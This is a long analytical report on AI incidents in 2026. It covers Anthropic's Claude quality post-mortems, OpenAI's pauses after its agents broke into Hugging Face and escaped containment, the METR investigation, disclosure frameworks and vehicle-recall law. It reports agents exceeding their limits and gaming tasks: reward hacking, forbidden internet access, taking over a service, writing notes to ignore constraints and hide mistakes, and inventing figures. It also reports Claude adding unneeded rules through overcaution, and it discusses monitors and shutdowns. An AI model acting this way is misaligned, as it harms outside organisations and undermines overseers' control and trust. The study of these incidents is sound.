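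The average rate of 0.8% also did not show how unevenly the bad answers were spread among users. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that a server that had handled a request was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Some users therefore had a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports contradicted each other. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

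Reading the failed conversations would have been the most direct way to investigate, but Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers can do so, especially if the user has not submitted the conversation as feedback. Engineers could see that people were complaining but often lacked the exact prompt and answer needed to reproduce a fault. There is a good case for keeping the controls, because users put confidential code and personal problems into chatbots. But the controls make it more important that users can easily submit a conversation that went wrong.

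### Three changes to Claude Code

The second post-mortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026), traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Customers whose own software called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

Claude writes out reasoning before it acts, and an effort setting influences how much. The first change was a deliberate reduction in that setting. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly less capable answers with much shorter waits. Users soon complained, and although Anthropic made the setting more visible, most of them stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, calling the lower default "the wrong tradeoff". The changelog for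 that day, as VentureBeat describes it, lists business and API customers but not individual subscribers, so some people may have had the lower default for longer. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026), an observational study, offers outside support for the users' preference for higher effort.

The second change, on 26 March, introduced the caching error described below. The third came on 16 April with a new model, Opus 4.7. The model tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6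 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. If the score fell from 80% to 77%, a comparison using 500 answers from each version would have a typical random error of 2.6 points, almost as large as the drop itself. To detect the drop four times out of five, with a false alarm one time in 20, engineers would need about 2,900 answers from each version, or fewer if they compared the versions question by question. Engineers who test many lines on many evaluations will also find some drops by chance. Seeing the drop on two models makes chance a less likely explanation, and deleting one sentence was easy enough that Anthropic did not need stronger proof.

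### The error that staff could not reproduce

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also temporarily store (cache) text they have already processed, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cache has expired and the servers must process the whole conversation again. Engineers decided to clear the old reasoning once at that point to shorten the conversation.

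Because of a bug, the program kept clearing Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current task disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The deletions also caused later requests to miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

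The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the error harder to reproduce. One, involving message queues, ran only on the servers that staff used. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff did not see it even when they tried the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic released the fix on 10 April.

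Customers can routinely encounter a condition that is rare in testing. Anthropic called sessions left idle for an hour a "corner case", but Willison reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) that he had 11 such sessions open when he read that. He estimated that he spent more time in them than in new sessions.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code changes to its AI code reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging for future reviews, but Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's newest Opus model when the bug shipped, so the result does not suggest that an ordinary customer's AI reviewer would have caught it then. The test also covered only one known bug, and Anthropic did not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms on sound code, which affects whether engineers will heed a real warning.

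### What users' logs could and could not show

On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the chipmaker AMD's AI group, filed a complaint on Claude Code's public issue tracker. It included an analysis of 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening or changing a file. Claude wrote the analysis from one engineer's logs, according to *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

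The clearest finding was that Claude was studying code less before editing it. Between 30 January and 12 February it read 6.6 files for every edit, but from 8 to 23 March it read 2.0. The share of edits to files that it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The analysis also estimated that the typical length of Claude's reasoning had fallen by 67% by late February. It attributed the change in editing to reduced reasoning and argued that the decline matched the rollout of a feature that hid the reasoning from users.

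Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed that conclusion. Posting on Hacker News as bcherny, he wrote that the feature changed only the display and did not affect how much Claude reasoned. He added that Claude might have mistaken reasoning missing from the saved transcripts for reasoning that never happened. This answers the argument about the hidden text, but according to the analysis, the reasoning had become shorter before the feature's rollout. To explain the earlier fall, Cherny pointed to adaptive thinking, introduced on 9 February, which lets the model decide how long to reason, and to the lower effort setting. The lower setting came in March, so it cannot explain a decline in February.

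The dates of the known changes show how hard it was for anyone to match symptoms to causes:

| Date in 2026 | Change | What users might notice | Listed as a cause in the post-mortem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Adaptive thinking | Little or no reasoning on some turns | No |
| 4 March | Lower default effort | Less thorough work | Yes |
| 5 to 12 March | Reasoning hidden from view | Apparent lack of reasoning | No |
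| 6 March | Shorter caching for some requests | Faster use of limits, though Anthropic disputed this | No |
| 26 March | Tighter session limits at peak hours | Faster use of limits | No |
| 26 March | Caching error | Forgetfulness and faster use of limits | Yes |
| 16 April | Limits on answer length | Worse code | Yes |

The post-mortem confirmed that Claude Code had become worse and that lower effort was one reason, but not that the decline began in February. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the symptoms Laurenzo reported as closely aligned with the three causes, but the dates fit less well. Files read per edit had fallen from 6.3 to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first confirmed fault. The caching error began on 26 March, so it could have affected only the last week of the logs, and the length limits came two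 weeks after Laurenzo's complaint.

The logs also have weaknesses. The engineer ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in March, spread over more projects, so the work itself had changed. The percentages for unread files imply only about 1,160 edits in the good period, compared with 14,900 in the bad one. A script to catch Claude stopping work too early fired 173 times after 8 March, but the engineer wrote it in response to that behaviour, so the lack of earlier firings proves little.

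Adaptive thinking remains a plausible fourth fault. After another user supplied the IDs of five problem sessions, Cherny read the transcripts and checked them against telemetry, the data that Claude Code sends back to Anthropic. He reported that effort had been set to high on every request, which ruled out the lower default as the cause, but that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. One user found that this made a huge difference, but the one who had supplied the sessions still got poor results. The post-mortem does not mention this possible fault. The exchange is still a good model for diagnosis because the user identified the bad answers and Anthropic checked the settings behind them, which only it could see.

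Some of the other public evidence was much weaker. A widely shared benchmark result showed Opus 4.6 falling from 83.3% to 68.3%, but VentureBeat reports that the first run used six tasks and the second used 30. On the six tasks common to both runs, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

### What Anthropic disclosed before the post-mortem

Anthropic knew about the caching error by 10 April, when it released the fix. The next day, according to VentureBeat, staff member Thariq Shihipar wrote that the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about declining quality. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to answer the magazine's specific questions on the record. Two days later, when Axios asked about the complaints, the company pointed to a 6 March post about the effort setting (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026).

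Anthropic had good reason to reject the theory that it was secretly weakening its models to save computing power, since nobody had produced solid evidence for it. But it could have told users about the caching error as soon as it had fixed it, before diagnosing the other faults. Fortune reported that users complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response. Rajesh Jethwa, a software executive quoted by LeadDev, called the post-mortem constructive but noted that it appeared about seven weeks after the first change.

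### Did the first set of promises fall short?

In September 2025, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, continuous quality checks on the systems serving real users, and faster tools for investigating user feedback. In April 2026, it promised to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, give its AI reviewer more of the surrounding code, and run broad evaluations for every change to the system prompt. It also promised a longer trial period and a gradual release for any change that might make Claude less capable.

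The 2026 faults were outside the models and the API, so even perfect checks on the servers could still have missed them. A test could find the caching error only by running Claude Code itself, leaving a session idle for an hour and then continuing it for several turns. No test could have prevented the effort change, because Anthropic had measured the loss in quality and accepted it.

However, Anthropic learned of the faults in much the same way. In both post-mortems, it explains that early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and both times its evaluations initially showed nothing wrong. Anthropic therefore fell short on its earlier promises about sensitive evaluations and user feedback, which would have helped with any kind of fault. It also introduced the length limits while investigating a decline in quality, relying on evaluations too narrow to catch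 the harm, which it would not have prevented even by fully keeping its promise about servers.

The April promises closely match the April faults, which leaves them open to the same problem. Gradual rollouts are the most general of them, because they let engineers compare users with and without a change, whatever the fault is. They help only if Anthropic measures something that reflects the quality of Claude's work. The number of files Claude reads per edit, or how often users interrupt it, might reveal a decline sooner than a benchmark would. Both measures come from the logs behind Laurenzo's complaint.

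### Disputes since April

Anthropic does not appear to have published another post-mortem on answer quality by early December 2026. It does report outages quickly. On 27 November, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) announced a rise in failed requests and, six minutes later, a fix. Servers can count failed requests automatically, but they record a poor answer as a completed request like any other.

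In its April post-mortem, Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades its models. In June, it released Claude Fable 5 with hidden safeguards that made the model less useful for developing advanced language models. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* reports that the company apologised and made the safeguards visible after researchers objected. The safeguards were meant to restrict one kind of use, not to save computing power. But Anthropic had given affected users worse help without telling them, which gave users a reason to doubt its next denial that it had degraded a model.

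In November, users complained that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). He attributed some of the complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude sets itself extra rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen this in two models and in its internal work. It advised users to ask Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones, and promised to correct the problem in future versions but gave no date.

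## OpenAI's internal models in 2026: pauses, investigations and conditions for resuming

OpenAI ran most of the models it paused in 2026 only for research and testing, so they had no customers, whereas Anthropic's customers kept using Claude while the company looked for its faults. The paused models worked as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks on their own, and in each case they acted outside the limits OpenAI had set. OpenAI could restart an internal model without anyone else's approval, unlike Cruise and Waymo, which needed California's approval before their driverless cars could return. It therefore set its own conditions for restarting the models and judged whether it had met them.

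### A long-running model returns to limited use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the company's pause of an internal model, which ended several weeks before publication. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its tests had missed. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its benchmark results only to the company's internal chat, but it published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but others had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

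OpenAI then added four safeguards. It turned the failures into new tests, and it trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, when its models had been more likely to forget them. It added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI also let users inspect long sessions more closely.

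Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Recreating the trigger is the right approach, but replaying a model is harder than replaying a robot's sensor data. The model's output is partly random, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not rebuild the situations perfectly, so the model might not attempt the same action again. A replay tests the monitor only if the model does attempt it. If the model misbehaved in ten replays, a monitor that misses a quarter of such actions would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten (0.75¹⁰).

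The severity ratings are also open to question. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on one machine, but it timed out and did nothing. OpenAI rated this near miss as low-severity, apparently because of the outcome.

OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since the model's return, but did not say how many sessions or hours that covered. It also let users decide what to do after an alarm, including telling the model to continue if the alarm looks false. Users know their own tasks best, but because they are waiting for the results, they may be too quick to dismiss an alarm.

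### A restart after a partial repair

On the day OpenAI published that account, its security staff found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking part in an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It already monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in this evaluation.

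In its technical report, OpenAI sets out the warning signs and its response:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent communicating through an unapproved channel, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 4 to 5 July | Agents' activity knocked out an internal software service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it |
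| 7 July | OpenAI resumed cybersecurity evaluations after rebuilding the service |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation and connect it with Hugging Face |

OpenAI's restart on 7 July followed a partial repair. The company had closed the route it knew agents had used to take control. On 6 July, three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed, which would have looked encouraging, but another succeeded about 35 hours later. The repair had removed some weaknesses in the agents' environment but had not addressed their tendency to look for others. The leaders handling the incident did not yet understand the pattern that colleagues had begun to see in May.

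OpenAI also did not make this return to service in stages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that after the approval to restart, researchers launched several large experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents. A first run with a few hundred agents might not have revealed the problem, but it would have limited how many agents could take part in it.

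Withdrawing the main model took longer than stopping the evaluation. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving its family of models had shut down, but on 29 July they found another saved version still running. A developer may have many copies of a model, and other models derived from it, spread across its computers, which can make them harder to track than a robotaxi company's cars. OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July, and it later moved the saved versions to restricted storage.

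### The August pause and its conditions

OpenAI paused work on much more than the one model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company's largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI acted partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because it had early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework.

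OpenAI resumed work in stages, examining each type separately. It gave priority in moving to the new, more isolated environments to safety research and to alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. Most of the conditions for resuming concerned where the models ran: stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access, and monitoring. The largest run had to wait for "more evidence of alignment", which is harder to demonstrate, and OpenAI set no public threshold for it.

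OpenAI now required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its released models, used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, the rule covered all use with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. After the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On 27 June, responders had let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have had to establish that the alarm was false.

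### Two investigations of one incident

OpenAI and METR both published their findings on 26 August, in reports of 37 and 91 pages according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR worked with Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Neither team saw all the evidence:

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Its own staff, with outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike | Two people from METR and one from Redwood |
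| Time | About five weeks | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits |
| Evidence | Its own systems, training runs and millions of past model runs | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine researchers |
| Use of the main model | None for its researchers after the incident | None |
| Main period covered | April to July | 7 to 13 July |
| Control over the text | OpenAI's own | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

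METR, the outside team, at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection can make an investigator think that agents did little else. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts found with a simpler and broader search. METR then revised its report substantially. Its account would have been less reliable if the inquiry had ended after the first two-day visit, as originally planned.

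METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The transcripts were so long that the three investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR found that they made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and it could not rule out deliberate deception. The investigators checked what they could by hand.

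METR also acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and said this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. It stood by its conclusions and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to them apart from the redactions METR marked. Quinn Emanuel faced a similar difficulty when it investigated Cruise, which was also its client.

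### What the two reports blame

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, describes four patterns in the models' behaviour. The models looked for ways to score well without doing the task as intended (reward hacking), kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI also blamed missing safeguards and its own failure to escalate early warnings.

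Both reports emphasize impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). METR cites an estimate from the evaluation's developers that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task and enough budget to keep trying for days has a strong reason to try another approach.

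The reports differ on what the agents were looking for from Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says they were looking for solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject the answers they already had. OpenAI's summary partly agrees with METR, and both reports find that the scorer would have accepted those answers. If the agents were studying the scorer, hiding the solutions more securely would not have helped much.

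Fixing the impossible tasks would prevent a repeat in this evaluation, but agents will meet impossible tasks elsewhere. The most likely root cause is in the training. OpenAI found that probing beyond the permitted limits became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model, and that training sometimes rewarded it. METR could not check this because its terms of reference did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the explanation that matters most for future models rests only on OpenAI's evidence.

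METR's terms also excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned repairs. OpenAI was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Neither report explains why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, or what evidence persuaded them to restart on 7 July. Similarly, neither of Cruise's two investigations assessed whether the fleet should have kept running.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, required by law if companies would not agree. METR also wants more access than it had, arguing that outside experts need to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to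 The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

OpenAI had a good reason to lock the main model away, but nobody could then test an explanation by changing the task and watching what the model did. Investigators can safely examine aircraft wreckage, but to study a dangerous model in action they would have to run it, preferably on a system with no connection to anything else. OpenAI kept the saved versions, so it could still allow such a study.

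### A disclosure framework without a deadline for the hardest cases

By early September, researchers and journalists were finding incidents that OpenAI had not announced. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts by agents on a long-dormant German wiki. OpenAI had known about the episode but had not disclosed it. The company said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

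OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September. It covers behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what they still do not know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the target times:

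- **Ready for disclosure:** six business days, for cases that need little further work.
- **Minor investigation:** 12 business days, for cases that need more technical review.
- **Larger investigation:** no fixed time, for complex cases that may require a wider safety review or notice to a third party.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident would have been classed as a larger investigation under these rules. The cases most likely to harm outsiders therefore have no deadline. One argument for this is that publishing too soon could expose weaknesses in somebody else's systems before they are repaired. But a deadline for privately warning the affected organisation would not carry that risk, and OpenAI could continue to investigate after giving the warning.

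According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI's published reports will describe what happened, any harm and how the company discovered the incident, and it can publish them before it has solved the problem. That should prevent long delays while engineers look for a complete fix. However, the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases to publish. The company said in its blog post that it hoped to develop more objective criteria with other companies, researchers and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

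*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six reports, which OpenAI published with the framework. An unreleased version of Astra wrote itself notes to disregard its normal constraints, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes about concealing mistakes. One model invented earnings figures after failing to find them. Another solved a problem itself but had no web page to cite, so it put a file online and cited that. In the last two cases, agents exchanged information through channels they were not supposed to use. The oldest example dated from October 2025, 11 months before OpenAI published it.

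OpenAI warned that these reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. The Astra notes appeared 27 times, for instance, but the reports include no equivalent of the mileage figures that NHTSA required from Cruise.

A case in Australia shows what can happen without a deadline for private warnings. In June, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The authorities learned of it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records, but for more than two months it did not warn the portal's operators to check their systems or preserve their logs. The operators had the best chance of finding harm that OpenAI could not see, which was a reason to warn them apart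 from any legal duty to report a critical safety incident.

### An alarm that worked and a shutdown that did not

On 20 September, four days after OpenAI published the framework, an internal research model gained limited internet access during training. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half more hours until someone stopped it manually.

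This was much faster than in July, when agents had internet access for nearly 12 days before OpenAI began stopping the evaluation. The quick alert in September supports OpenAI's August claim that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But an alert only prevents harm if the run is then stopped, and if the 30-minute rule applied, this run continued for about two hours past the limit. Acknowledging an alert confirms only that someone has seen it, so staff also needed a way to confirm that the machines had stopped.

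OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said publicly that work would resume once it had validated its repairs and completed further adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat a system's defences. TechSpot's account suggests that the incident report came out on Friday 25 September, which would be five business days after the event and within the shortest target in the new framework.

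OpenAI will not resume training the model and plans a new run with additional alignment improvements. This is stricter than its decision on the long-running model, which it retrained and returned to service. A new run also avoids the need to choose an earlier version to roll back to. The Hugging Face investigation found that some unwanted behaviours grew gradually during a run, so it may not be obvious which earlier versions were free of them. A new run will not help much, though, if it uses the same tasks and rewards as the old one.

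### What OpenAI tested before 1 October

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, and announced the resumption on 23 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had tightened security and barred internet access. It also had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired before restarting training. Shutdown had failed during the response, and OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, says the company had improved both its shutdown and monitoring systems.

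This was far better evidence than OpenAI had on 7 July, when it had repaired known weaknesses but had not done a comparable search for others. It still does not show how many weaknesses the search missed. Engineers can estimate that number by having two teams search independently and comparing their findings, but OpenAI published no such comparison. If each team finds ten weaknesses and five appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 (10 × 10 ÷ 5). The teams have found 15 between them, so about five remain. If the lists hardly overlap, many more probably remain. The method works only if the teams search independently, and two teams of agents based on the same model might well overlook the same weaknesses.

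OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that take effort, which matters because persistence was one of the patterns OpenAI had blamed in August.

The internet ban is a broad restriction, like keeping Waymo's cars off every freeway. It depends on engineers configuring the network correctly rather than on a model's compliance. A configuration error gave the September model its access, so OpenAI needs to test the restriction before the restart and keep checking it afterward.

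No outside organisation had confirmed all the repairs. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported separate weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Many of these notices came from a review of past activity, which OpenAI began after the Hugging Face incident, so they are not evidence that the new safeguards were failing.

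The accounts of 23 and 24 October contain no report of a further escape since the restart. Three weeks without one would prove little, because the September incident came two months after the Hugging Face shutdown, and much of OpenAI's work was on hold for part of those two months.

### Patching failures or removing their cause

OpenAI's approach is to let a model work under limited conditions, watch it closely, and use each failure to improve its tests, training and safeguards. It argues that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do. It reported that improving the long-running model's performance on tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour in use.

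In his newsletter thezvi, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing that model and publishing a candid account, but he thought the company was too calm about what it had found. In his view, a model that works around its restrictions to finish a task has a basic fault in what it is trying to do. He compared it to an employee whom a company would dismiss for repeatedly trying to get around the rules. He thought OpenAI's approach could succeed if the company used each incident to find that fault. But if it patched one failure after another, he wrote, it was "sitting on a time bomb", because more capable models would find holes that the patches did not cover.

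He also noted that some of the known escapes came to light because the models openly reported what they had done, so an escape by a model with a reason to conceal it might never be counted. OpenAI's monitoring of whole sessions partly addresses this problem because it does not rely on models to report their own escapes.

Events since July give some support to both sides. Agents acted outside their limits again in September, after two months of repairs, as Mowshowitz would have expected. However, monitoring detected the failure within minutes this time, and it ended in under three hours when it might have lasted for days.

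OpenAI reported that giving models the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce their propensity to attack infrastructure in the evaluation more than a hundredfold, without eliminating it. METR counted about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face. If a hundredfold reduction applied equally to them, about seven would still have taken part. That would be a great improvement, but even seven could have drawn in others, because agents shared what they learned and one agent's discovery had been enough to involve hundreds more. The reduction also lasts only while the instructions and software are in place, and OpenAI had deliberately left them out of the July evaluation.

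OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models that recognise a broken task and ask for help or stop, and is teaching them to distrust instructions from other agents. If the July behaviour grew because training rewarded it, changing the rewards addresses the cause directly. But a model could learn to stop only in situations that resemble the ones it practised on, a concern Adler also raised about training against sycophancy.

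Engineers could test for this by keeping some types of incident out of training. For example, they could train a model on broken coding tasks, then give it an impossible research task with a tempting way to cheat. If it doesn't cheat there either, the training has probably changed something general. If it improves only on coding tasks, the critics are right about that remedy. Engineers can't tell which has happened by testing the model on the incident that prompted the repair.

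OpenAI does not claim to have removed the cause. In August, Mowshowitz quoted Altman as telling the reporter Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Kai Chen, its head of alignment research, said in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed". On that account, the restart on 1 October was a return under restrictions, with safeguards expected to contain a fault that was still present. The Cambrian line ran for more than a year on the same basis, with daily checks on its speed limits, but an AI model may find ways around the checks placed on it.

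## What the law requires after an incident and who can withdraw a system

OpenAI chose its own deadlines for reporting misbehaviour by its models and set none for the most serious cases. The law already sets deadlines for robotaxi companies and is beginning to set them for developers of the most capable AI models. The main rules in the United States and the European Union compare as follows.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Power over the system | Stated test for return |
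|---|---|---|---|---|
| US recall rule (49 CFR Part 573) | The manufacturer or NHTSA determines that a defect affects safety | 5 working days | NHTSA can determine a defect itself | None; the manufacturer describes its remedy |
| US crash-reporting order | A crash with automation engaged in the previous 30 seconds | 5 days if serious; otherwise the 15th of the next month | None in the order | None |
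| California's robotaxi rules | Crashes, recalls, police notices, stranded vehicles | From the same day to quarterly | The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit | The DMV is satisfied that the company has addressed the deficiencies |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | Authorities must take appropriate measures within 7 days | None in the article |
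| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | None; the state can seek penalties | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same definition as SB 53 | 72 hours | Fines | None known |

### Two five-day deadlines

The two federal vehicle rules both allow five days for a serious problem but start counting at different moments. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015), known as Part 573, starts the period when the manufacturer or the agency determines that a defect affects safety, but sets no fixed deadline for making that determination. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the first construction-zone recall on 8 June 2026. The company filed its report four working days later, which was within the limit but 62 days after one of its cars first drove into a closed zone.

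The crash-reporting order leaves less room for delay. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five calendar days to report a serious crash, counted from "notice", which includes any information from any source, even an unverified news story. The order covers automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems that both steer and control speed. The five-day deadline applies if a crash kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user. For automated driving systems, it also applies if a vehicle has to be towed. Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully risk penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

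Cruise filed its reports under an older version of this order, which required an update after ten days even if nothing had changed. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency no longer requires updates at fixed intervals. A company now has until the 15th of the following month to report materially new information, so a fact it learns on 1 October is not due until 15 November. This avoids reports with nothing new in them, but six weeks is a long time to wait for a fact as serious as a car having dragged someone. Cruise could not have used that delay, because its staff knew about the dragging well before a five-day report would have been due.

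The report form covers the vehicle, its movement before the crash, the damage and the worst injury alleged, and it includes a written narrative. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential. Confidentiality makes it harder for witnesses or local officials to notice when a company has left something out, as Cruise did.

The order runs until April 2028. In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep it in its current form, and the agency plans to make it a permanent regulation.

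### Reporting a defect before there is a remedy

Part 573 lets a manufacturer report a defect before a repair is ready. The first report needs only the manufacturer's name, the vehicles affected, and a description of the defect and its risk. The manufacturer can send the rest later, including the share of vehicles likely to have the defect, a chronology of the events that led it to decide the defect exists, and the remedy. It must send each missing item within five working days of confirming it. It must also amend the report within five working days of learning something new about which vehicles are affected, how many there are, or how it will repair them.

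This is why Waymo could describe its construction-zone remedy in general terms in June and in detail in July. NHTSA received the amended report three working days after the last car got the update. Manufacturers must also keep reporting on a recall long after they file it. NHTSA's letter about Waymo's flood recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists eight quarterly status reports followed by three annual ones, or about five years of reporting.

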